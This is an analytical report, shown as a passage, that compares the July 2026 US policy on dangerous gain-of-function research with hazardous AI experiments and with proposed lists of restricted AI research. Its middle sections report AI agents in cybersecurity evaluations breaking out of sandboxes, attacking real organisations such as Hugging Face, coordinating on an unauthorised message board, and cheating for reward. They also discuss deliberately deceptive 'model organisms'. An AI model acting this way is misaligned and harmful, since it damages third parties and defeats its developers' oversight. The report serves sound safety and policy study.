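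If the funding agency is interested, it requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it involves no DGOF research. The virologist might drop the altered viruses and use only the strains from farms, or study noninfectious fragments of the virus. She would also list safeguards, such as better cybersecurity, restricted laboratory access and telling a journal about the risks before submitting a paper.

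The policy's definition of a mitigation plan is confusing. It states that such a plan is not a plan for performing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, this would require the virologist to redesign her project until it was no longer even potential DGOF research, although the policy elsewhere allows agencies to fund potential DGOF research after review. The drafters probably meant only that safeguards cannot make a prohibited experiment acceptable.

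The assessment and plan then go to a single, government-wide independent third-party review body. Its members are to include officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics, public health and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies must have a chance to contribute information. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. An expedited review of no more than 30 days is available if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The ban on DGOF research still applies under expedited review.

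The agency decides whether to fund a project. The review body's recommendation is "final", but its stated role is to inform the agency's decision, and the policy does not specify whether an agency may fund a project the body has advised against. This omission could matter a good deal, because the agency may want the results as much as the virologist does.

If the agency funds the modified project, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the risk increases, she must stop and notify the university and the agency, which decide whether the project needs a new plan or further review. If the work may have become DGOF research, she must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. The mousepox researchers of 2001 would have faced this duty if their unexpected result had met the definition. The altered virus would already exist when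 the work stopped, and the policy does not specify what should happen to it.

The virologist might have saved herself months by falsely attesting that her project fell into neither category. The agency could still have noticed, since it has to review the attestations for every proposal it is considering. The independent body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, though the policy sets no minimum rate. Even at the maximum rate, a single false attestation would have a 75% chance of escaping the random audit.

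The government can punish a violation by revoking current funding and excluding the offender from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. A university may be liable for its employee's violation, and the penalties can apply to a failure to recognise unanticipated DGOF research as well as to a deliberate lie. Funding agencies must also state in each award that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq lists possible liability under the False Claims Act, the law against obtaining federal money by deception, among the risks for institutions. Penalties this large should make universities careful, though an agency might hesitate to cut off a major research university over one disputed judgement.

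The policy would not have prohibited the same project if a private foundation had paid for it. But a university that receives any federal life-sciences money must check its privately funded projects for such work and report it once a year. Under this rule, NIH could have learned of the disputed Boston University experiments from an annual report, though possibly after they had finished.

### Is this a move away from lists?

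The US Government presents the policy as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. The Department of Health and Human Services made a narrower claim in its announcement, saying that the policy focuses on the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens" (extract in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*). *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), an update for members of a federation of scientific societies, draws the same contrast.

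The seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy are essentially the seven effects from the DURC policy of 2012. The new policy drops the older one's list of agents, so it covers more organisms. It also denies funding where the 2012 policy required a plan to reduce the risk.

This affects experiments that caused problems under the older rules. Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting both the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and experiments like the H5N1 ferret studies. The Boston University coronavirus would no longer escape review just because it was not on a list of agents. But reviewers would still have to decide which of its two parent strains to compare it with, and the policy has no rule for choosing.

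The policy also restricts funding based on where research takes place and who conducts it, which has little to do with experimental risk. It bars federal funding for any life-sciences research in a "country of concern", and for research anywhere else outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Officials are to draw up the list of names and review it at least once a year. Even a harmless study of plant growth would be ineligible if it took place in a listed country. For other countries, the funding agency assesses the threat and whether the institution can provide adequate oversight.

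The policy does not measure risk in the usual way, by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. Suppose one experiment has a 2% chance of producing a virus that would kill a million people, and another has a 40% chance of producing one that would kill a thousand. If every such virus escaped, the expected deaths would be 20,000 for the first experiment and 400 for the second. Yet a reviewer who applied the policy's thresholds separately might dismiss the first outcome as "highly unlikely" and prohibit the second experiment. A sensible reviewer would probably avoid this by treating 2% as non-trivial when the stakes were so high, but the policy does not tell reviewers to lower the likelihood threshold as the possible harm increases.

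### Clear standard or vague wording?

The US Government's page for the policy describes it as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective policies. Many scientists were less sure. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording could complicate the rules. The policy does replace several sets of rules with one, but its central terms are still subjective. Universities have strong reasons to interpret these terms cautiously, since a mistake could cost them years of funding, and this caution could discourage work that nobody meant to stop.

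*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for DGOF research to help both human experts and AI systems review proposals. Such criteria would make decisions more consistent, but any criterion precise enough for a checklist could fail to cover unexpected cases, as the old agent list did.

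Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and approves of its separate treatment of borderline research because he thinks no set of lists can be complete. This is a good argument for giving a review body some discretion, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the ban itself, because the ban and the review both start from the same seven outcomes. Those outcomes are broad, but the drafters still mentioned mirror organisms by name.

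Members of Congress have proposed a more flexible list. The Risky Research Review Act, as published by the Office of Rep. Morgan Griffith, lists types of high-risk research and would let a board add categories by majority vote. Under the July policy, OSTP must review the rules at least every four years. A board could respond faster to a new hazard, but researchers would be less certain about what the rules would cover next year.

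Other critics object to the ban's effect on useful research. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts argue that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The effect depends on how reviewers treat borderline cases. The loss may be small if they allow most countermeasure work after modest changes, but if they treat every realistic chance of a listed outcome as a substantial risk, the government could refuse to fund studies it needs in an emergency.

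### Why computational work is exempt

The policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, without giving an explicit reason. The reason may be that its definition of DGOF research covers research "with a biological agent", and a design on a computer is not an agent until someone makes it.

For example, the pig virologist would not need the independent review to develop a model that predicts which changes would let the virus evade the vaccine. If she then proposed to make one of the predicted viruses, she would have to assess that experiment like any other. But the government could not fund the model if she developed it with an institution in a country of concern, even if it covered only harmless organisms.

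The exemption protects much ordinary biology, since computational models have many uses and cannot infect anyone. It also leaves a gap, because a detailed design for a harmful agent could be an information hazard, which the policy recognises among the consequences that can make an experiment dangerous. Someone could copy the design and have it made in a laboratory that receives no federal money.

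OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including purely computational research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy refers to the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on using it in hazardous biological projects. The policy sets no deadline for the group and gives it no power to approve or stop research. Monitoring could help officials decide whether to narrow the exemption, but a dangerous project could go ahead in the meantime.

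The government can also intervene when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. Researchers often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening can catch orders for known hazards, but it may miss a new design that doesn't resemble anything the company has learned to look for. In November 2026, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), from the research training provider CITI Program, advised organisations to start preparing for new federal requirements before the procurement deadlines. Homeland Security News Wire's *Recent stories* lists a report in *Science* that biosecurity experts had given the new rules "tempered praise". It also lists a proposal in *Nature* by Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey that policies on dual-use research of concern should reflect the risks from AI.

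### What has happened since July

The independent review body was due 90 days after the policy's date, about 18 October 2026. The agencies' guidance for research institutions and the list of entities of concern were due after 120 days, about 17 November. As of 4 December 2026, searches of news and official pages had found no announcement of any of the three. Recent notices can take time to appear in search results, so the government may still have met its deadlines.

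The policy confusingly gives two periods for agency guidance. One section gives departments 180 days, until about 16 January 2027, to issue guidance on how they will carry out the policy. A later section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to the research community, uses the shorter period. Universities have 180 days to set up their review committees and appoint the officials who will certify applications.

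The suspension under the executive order continues until the guidance and the review body are both in place. NIH has told researchers that projects already identified as potential DGOF research remain paused, and that it will process them under the new procedure once the suspension ends. For now, a project that the policy might eventually allow gets the same treatment as one it prohibits. The pig virologist could finish her risk assessment and redesign her experiment, but she could not start the work with federal money until a review body existed to consider it.

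## When is an AI experiment hazardous?

Like a biological experiment, an AI experiment can do harm through an accident during the work, misuse of what it produces, or misuse of the knowledge it yields. Each has a documented case, but only the accidents have clearly hurt anyone so far. In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during safety tests. The concern about deliberately flawed models and computer-designed poisons is still mostly what somebody could do with them.

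### Tests that reached real computers

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To test its skill at attacking computer networks, they may hide secret data on another machine and have the model break in and retrieve it. The model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands and take many steps without a person approving each one. It should stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. For these tests, developers often switch off some of the safeguards used in their public products, because they can learn little about a model's attack skills if it refuses to attack.

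In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, while looking for solutions to the test, the agents found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the answer by cheating, and they kept attacking to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scoring program did not perform.

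Outsiders have examined part of this account. Two staff from METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates and redacted the report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

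The trouble began earlier, in May, when agents started leaving messages for one another during training runs. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. Security staff made repairs, testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day the agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

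Biologists have a duty to halt work that may have become DGOF research. A similar duty to halt AI experiments at the first breach of isolation might have ended OpenAI's experiment in May or June, but only if it covered training runs as well as evaluations, because the first signs appeared during training.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

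| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
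| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions against concluding much from this because the three incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison. The two organisations Anthropic had reached before publishing had not noticed the intrusions.

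Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This seems fair for the connection that Anthropic and its partner left open, which a check beforehand could have found. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real system. OpenAI had a harder problem because its agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

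The biologists' distinction between biosafety and biosecurity is less useful here, because the accident took the form of an attack that no person intended. Both companies maintain that the safeguards in their public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. The hazard came from testing very capable models without those safeguards in a place where they could reach other people's computers.

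### Models with faults built in

Biologists study fruit flies and mice, which they call model organisms, to learn about other species. AI safety researchers use the term for a model they deliberately train to have a bad trait, such as deceiving its users, so that they can study it. They usually study misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims the developers did not intend. In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), an interview series on AI research, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic discusses two such projects on how these traits arise and whether further training can remove them.

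*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal by researchers at Anthropic, makes the main case for this work. A model that is good at deception may pass every test for it, so when an ordinary model passes, researchers cannot tell whether the tests failed or there was no deception to find. If they deliberately build deception into a model, they know it is there and can see which tests catch it.

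The same approach can test remedies. If researchers made many models that behave well in training and badly afterwards, and a standard training method removed the fault from all of them, this would be some evidence that the fault is unlikely to survive in practice. The proposal describes such a reassuring result as unlikely, but someone who doubts the danger could run the same experiment. The proposal also argues that AI companies and governments will want better evidence than philosophical argument before they accept costly restrictions, and that a working example of the failure would provide it.

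*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to isolate antisocial behaviour in a controlled setting. The researchers first measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 318 people, then gave frontier language models a small amount of extra training related to those traits. This reliably produced models with "dark personas". Such a model might cause harm if someone put it to use or passed it on.

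*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether a family of training methods weakens bad behaviour in faulty models or makes it worse. The researchers built four kinds of faulty model for this, including one that learned five ways of cheating for reward. They could not easily have used naturally occurring faults, because it is often unclear which behaviour is faulty and what caused it.

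Critics object that creating a dangerous AI system in order to understand the danger amounts to gain-of-function research. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asks whether intuitions about altered microbes should apply to AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that researchers who train a system to be harmful may uncover abilities much more dangerous than they expected. It concludes that such work may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and care in sharing the results.

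Defenders reply that many of these experiments could not cause a serious leak. A small model that flatters its users, for example, would be a mere nuisance if it leaked. *Three types of model organism*, a short online essay, shows that the resemblance to gain-of-function work varies with the purpose. Some researchers slightly alter a realistic training process and observe what goes wrong. Others make a fault as hard as possible to detect, to test a safety method against the worst case. The essay compares the work to gain-of-function research when researchers try to build the very system they fear, such as a model that schemes to achieve its own goal. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that training a model to have a dangerous capability just to see how difficult this is would be an even closer parallel.

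The two-part test in the July 2026 policy does not apply to these cases, but it helps to sort them. A researcher who builds a deceptive model "seeks" a bad outcome, so a rule based only on the trait would prohibit the whole field. The second part of the test is whether significant harm to society could result, which depends on what else the model can do and who can get hold of it. A tendency to deceive matters far more in a model that can break into a company's servers than in one that can barely write a working program.

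The most informative experiments are also likely to be the most hazardous. The 2023 proposal starts with crude demonstrations, in which researchers practically tell the model to misbehave, and works towards faults that arise in normal training or even despite efforts to prevent them. Another goal is to combine the separate elements of an AI takeover in a complete demonstration. Each step would make the evidence more convincing, but it would also make the model more like the dangerous AI that everyone wants to avoid.

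The benefits are also somewhat uncertain. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that one kind of result about these models' internals depends strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. The essay on types of model organism suggests building several versions by independent methods and trusting only what they have in common. This is good scientific practice, but it requires making more of these hazardous models.

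Developers can also create a harmful model by accident. Nobody at OpenAI intended to build a model that would attack Hugging Face, but the company found that a training run had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. It has since quarantined the research model's weights. A rule that covered only intentional model organisms would not have applied to that model.

### Forty thousand molecules and no poison

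The best-known case of harmful knowledge began when the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company had always used its software to find medicines and avoid toxic effects. Its scientists had never considered how the software could be misused, and they decided to find out by trying.

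In a paper published in 2022, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described redirecting a model that normally proposed drugs so that it searched for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, on an in-house server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules predicted to be more toxic. Ekins reproduces the paper in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

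Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules for the study, so it did not show that any particular new molecule is toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computer methods in cancer research, limits the finding to how easily someone can redirect such a search and how many candidates it will return. The company's explanation, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, calls the work "incredibly preliminary" and adds that the team had not looked into whether a chemist could make some of the other molecules the AI had designed.

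von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, is more dismissive. He agrees that these tools are open to misuse, but says that practically everyone in the field already knew it. In his view a weapon designed this way is very unlikely to become a real threat, because a prediction of toxicity does not establish that anyone could produce the substance affordably or would have a use for it. He fears that alarming headlines will lead to rules that obstruct drug research and leave a determined government untouched.

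His doubts about the weapons are persuasive, but the publication may still have done harm, because people outside the field also learned of the idea. The company reports that some of them emailed to ask for the molecules, which it says it would never share. Their motives are unknown, and a few may just have been curious chemists.

The paper also did some good. Ekins lists talks with White House officials and the Australia Group within months of publication. It is unclear whether these led to better safeguards.

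Spiez approved the paper before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more details after the authors had censored themselves. But no one appears to have reviewed the idea before the team ran the search. Ekins has since asked, "should it have even happened?", and now recommends weighing benefits against risks before such work starts. The July 2026 policy would not have required that assessment, because it exempts purely computational work and does not cover synthetic nerve agents.

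The study also shows that a rule would need to treat an experiment's products differently from the knowledge it yields. The team could keep the list of molecules private or delete it, but after publication nobody could take back the discovery that the search was quick and cheap.

### How far is a model like a pathogen?

A ban makes more sense for an experiment that creates a more transmissible virus than for an evaluation of an AI model's dangerous capabilities. Cancelling the virus experiment prevents the virus from being made, but an AI company that cancels an evaluation still has the model, with the same abilities, and knows less about it. To prohibit the hazard itself, officials would have to restrict the training run that creates the model. Model organisms are closer to the virus case, because the researcher makes something that would not otherwise exist.

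Model weights are also easier to copy than a virus. A stolen virus sample needs careful handling and someone who knows how to grow it, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights perfectly at almost no expense and send them anywhere. After a developer publishes weights, it cannot recall the copies or check that people have deleted them, so containment is no longer possible. This is a strong argument for forbidding the release of a hazardous model, or at least for requiring permission first. The same applies to publishing a hazardous method.

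A copied model file does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas an escaped virus can spread from person to person unaided. The most capable models usually need large numbers of specialised chips, which limits who can run them and lets the operator shut a model down by switching off the chips. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of trouble, and OpenAI also stopped its test and later delayed some training. A health authority cannot stop an influenza virus this way once it has begun to circulate. Being able to stop an experiment favours containment over a ban for a model that stays on its developer's computers.

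People can switch off a model only after they notice what it is doing. OpenAI's security staff connected the attack to their own agents a week after the main intrusion ended, and Anthropic's earliest incidents went undetected for about three months. Shutting down a model also doesn't retrieve the data it has already taken.

The protection that computing costs provide may not last either. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that governments may have to limit the spread of some capabilities altogether if models strongly favour attackers, if nobody can control them, or if the available defences are too intrusive. Because these conditions are hard to predict, the paper recommends setting up precautionary mechanisms in advance.

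The difference that most complicates containment is that a model, unlike a virus, can search for weaknesses in its barriers and tell other models about them. OpenAI's agents did something very similar, and they found a new route soon after engineers had closed the old ones. An unchanged sandbox that contained last year's model may therefore fail to contain this year's. Developers would need to test the barriers against an attacker at least as capable as the model inside, and use monitoring that the model could not disable.

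The Asilomar deferrals, which could end once containment improved, were a sensible answer to a similar difficulty. An equivalent AI rule could forbid testing a highly capable model without its usual safeguards until the developer had shown that the sandbox was strong enough. This would hinder research less than a permanent ban, and it would not rely on the model behaving well. The drawback is that the safest sandbox has no internet connection, and a model may perform differently there than in the real world. Anthropic wants AI developers to discuss how much realism is worth the risk. After the incidents of 2026, developers should have to justify an open connection before the test begins.

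## Which lists of restricted AI research have been proposed?

Since 2019, several groups of researchers have proposed lists of AI research to restrict, as biologists did for research on pathogens. The lists are hard to compare because they cover different things. Some cover abilities a model might have, one covers training data, and one covers whole lines of work on algorithms and computer chips. They also differ in strictness, from a label that raises awareness to an international ban with inspectors.

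| Proposal | What it names | What would follow | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review parameters for "forbidden knowledge" (2019) | Features of a risky finding | Limits on sharing it | Researchers, journal editors, committees or a state agency |
| Biology's seven categories, rewritten for language models (2023) | Ways in which language models can do harm | Testing and shared responsibility | Companies, researchers and regulators |
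| Capabilities of concern for biological AI (2025) | What a model can do | Tests before release, then safeguards | Developers and governments |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence (2025) | Work on training methods and chips | Monitoring or prohibition | National agencies and an international body |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (2026) | Data for training models | Controlled access | An independent board and local committees |
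| Red-line statements (2024 and 2025) | Behaviours and uses of AI | Calls for international rules | Governments |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act (2024) | Products and uses | A legal ban with fines | Authorities in the EU |

### Biology's seven categories, rewritten

Grinbaum and Adomaitis wrote a counterpart for large language models to each of the seven categories of dual-use research that the US biosecurity advisory board had adopted. Most of these entries are not useful in a list of experiments because they do not distinguish some projects from others.

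| Category in biology | Counterpart for language models | Does it pick out an experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful effects | People can use models for disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks | No. It covers any capable model |
| Weaker immunity | Models outpace fact-checking, watermarks and content moderation, and can slip errors into computer code or medical text | Partly. It covers attempts to defeat a particular safeguard, but also general progress |
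| Resistance to treatment or evasion of detection | Models behave unpredictably, and developers release them without enough protection against copying | Partly. It identifies a careless release, which comes after the experiment |
| Greater stability or spread | Models can disguise malicious code or intent, and produce text faster than people can check it | Yes, for the disguise. Every language model is fast |
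| Wider host range | Falling costs let more people build and misuse models | No. It describes a trend |
| More susceptible population | People rely more on models and lose trust in sources of information | No. It describes society |
| New or revived agent | Models develop new abilities that bring new harms, and can automate cyberattacks | Partly. A developer could train a model to attack computers, but any large training run might produce new abilities |

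Only the entry on disguising malicious activity clearly describes work that a researcher could propose and a committee could reject. It would fit better under evasion of detection.

In biology, the entry on host range concerns which species a pathogen can infect. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also change the meaning of this entry, applying it to the number of people who could carry out an attack. They point to research groups that have found cheap ways to reproduce or fine-tune capable models. Making models cheaper is one of the most common aims in AI research, so a rule based on this entry would cover much of the field.

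Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on powerful generative AI, including language models, counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC). But when a label meant for a small part of a field covers all of it, reviewers can no longer use it to choose which projects to examine.

Their recommendations include standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, better training data and hidden watermarks in generated text, but no prohibitions. Most of these measures apply to a finished model, whatever experiment produced it. They also want minimal limits on openly published models, and worry that heavy rules would shut out less established research teams.

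Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that the proposal would be hard to enforce, because biology's rules relied on government grants, whereas private companies fund most work on large language models. They put more weight on the label's symbolic and political value, since it would show that governments take the technology seriously. It might well do so, but it would not specify which experiments a laboratory should cancel.

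### Questions about a finding

Hagendorff had taken a different approach four years earlier. He used "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that people consider too sensitive or dangerous to produce or share, and proposed five parameters for assessing it:

- how much harm it could do, from minor harm to one person to casualties across a society;
- how soon someone could obtain and use it;
- how easily people could get access to it;
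- how much skill they would need;
- how readily others would notice the research or its misuse.

One of his examples is a 2018 study in which Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang trained software to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They warned that their findings exposed a threat to the safety of gay men and women. Photographs of faces are easy to collect, and victims might never learn how someone had identified them. But they also argued that staying silent would deprive people of the chance to protect themselves. John Leuner, who later repeated the study, withheld the source of his data.

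The parameters help to organise this argument but cannot settle it, because Hagendorff gives no weights and no score at which a finding becomes forbidden. A high rating also means more danger on some parameters, such as the scale of harm, and less on others, such as the skill required. His table lists commercially available knowledge under "low" ease of access and classified knowledge under "high", which seems backwards.

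Hagendorff considers restrictions on foundational research misguided because machine learning has so many uses. If research is to be limited at all, he would limit only very specific applied work, such as some research on synthetic video, and even those limits trouble him because they would reduce scientific freedom. Elsewhere in the same paper, he calls it an ethical requirement to refrain from researching or publishing in certain areas. He concludes that limits should apply to how researchers share their results.

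That would leave the decision with research teams, institutions, journal editors and committees, at least until a state set up an AI agency. Editors could reject a paper or delay it while others checked how the results could be misused. But companies don't have to publish in journals, and academics can post a paper online without review. Hagendorff cites mathematicians who were asked whether they would publish a dangerous algorithm, such as one that breaks encryption. They typically said they would post it immediately.

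He has a good answer to the common excuse that someone else will do the work anyway. Others might not do it, and a researcher who abstains may influence them to abstain too. This supports restraint even where nobody can enforce it, but the argument is weaker when a single defector could publish the method for everyone.

### Capabilities of biological models

Lists for biological AI can be narrower because biologists have spent decades deciding which outcomes they fear most. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) considered models trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. They started with the outcomes in the short-lived US policy of May 2024 and worked out what a model would have to do to help someone achieve each one.

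The result covers nine outcomes from Category 1 of that policy and four from Category 2, which dealt with potential pandemic pathogens. For a change of host range, the corresponding capability is designing proteins or genomes that would let an animal pathogen infect people. For evasion of detection, it is designing a genetic sequence that works like a known one but looks different enough to pass screening. According to Pannu and colleagues, as of 2025 scientists had fully realised and validated only one of the examples, the design of viral variants that escape immunity.

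This is an improvement on a list that covers every language model. A model that finds tumours in scans, for example, has none of these capabilities. But some entries are still broader than they look. One covers models that predict how an outbreak will spread, with and without containment measures, which would be very useful to health agencies. Others cover fast laboratory methods for collecting data on virulence or transmission, which researchers can sometimes use without AI.

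Pannu and colleagues reject pathogen lists as the basis for testing models, but would keep them for controlling access to whole organisms. Their reasoning resembles the case in biology for replacing lists of agents with lists of outcomes. They add that a list can give people a false sense of security about anything not on it.

Developers would test a model for capabilities of concern before release and compare the results with a threshold set in advance. Having such a capability would not make a model illegal, but a model that exceeded the threshold might need restricted access, further training to remove dangerous knowledge, or a government review of its risks and benefits. Pannu and colleagues would have developers test first for capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a contagious disease, unlike a toxin, can spread without limit.

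The testing itself can be hazardous. To find out whether a model's design for a more transmissible virus worked, someone would have to make the virus, and the US policy of July 2026 would probably bar federal funding for that experiment. The US Government has therefore sought "peaceful proxy" evaluations, in which a model performs a similar but safer task. Such a test is useful only if success on the safer task predicts success on the dangerous one.

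Tests before release also come too late to stop anyone from building the model. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, would move the review to the planning stage. They propose two triggers, either of which would be enough:

1. Developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern.
2. They plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data.

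If a project met either condition, reviewers would assess its risks and benefits separately, combine the two assessments and recommend proportionate precautions. These might include leaving some data out of training or limiting who could use the model. Hanke and colleagues expect that only a small fraction of biological models would need the full review. They cite a survey of more than 1,100 such models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguards against misuse.

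Hanke and colleagues' argument depends on a difference between biological models and chatbots. Scientists often build a biological model for a single purpose that they know from the start. EVEScape, for example, was meant to predict which mutations would let a virus escape immunity, so its designers could have answered the question about capabilities before they began. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that the answer would be less obvious for a biological model with many uses.

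This proposal is the closest parallel in AI to the old DURC policies. Like them, it applies before the work starts, relies on a list of outcomes, and leads to precautions. It would be voluntary at first, with researchers flagging their own projects and funders checking during grant review. If it proved useful and practical, Hanke and colleagues would make it compulsory for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

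### Restricting data instead of experiments

The second trigger uses a classification from *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Its five Biosecurity Data Levels sort information by what a model could learn from it. They are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the levels in the two systems do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
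|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross into people, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
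| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect people more transmissible, harmful or resistant to treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Which changes would make potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

Some early evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, excluded certain viral data from training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When other researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting unfamiliar human viruses and variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. Leaving data out of one model is therefore not enough if anyone can download both the model and the missing data.

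Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments for the two highest levels. A scientist would send a program to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way. If someone trained a model on the most hazardous data, the operator would also keep the model's weights inside the system. Training large models there would require expensive computing equipment, which Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to help fund.

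Bloomfield and colleagues also try to correct faults in biology's older rules. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classifications, so that the agency funding the research would not also judge its risk. Their rules would apply to all scientists, with or without government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. They also want policymakers to lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when rapid sharing could save lives.

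Like an agent list, a data list is practical because a reviewer can compare a dataset with a written description, but the current descriptions are not precise enough for this. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the DURC policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", yet define their own levels as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They expect the Board to replace this wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

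The scheme would cover only new data, so it could not withdraw what is already public. It also assumes that a model needs data closely related to the dangerous task. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use genetic sequences to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If models become good at working without those measurements, the levels would need revision. For now, I expect the controls would slow misuse more than prevent it.

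### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that fears a different danger, human extinction caused by AI much more capable than people at every mental task. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building such "superintelligence" until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

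The treaty would set compute thresholds, which restrict training runs based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. It would prohibit new training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as many operations. The treaty would let people keep using existing models.

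A limit on computation would not hold by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Article VIII of the draft is meant to prevent this by restricting four kinds of research:

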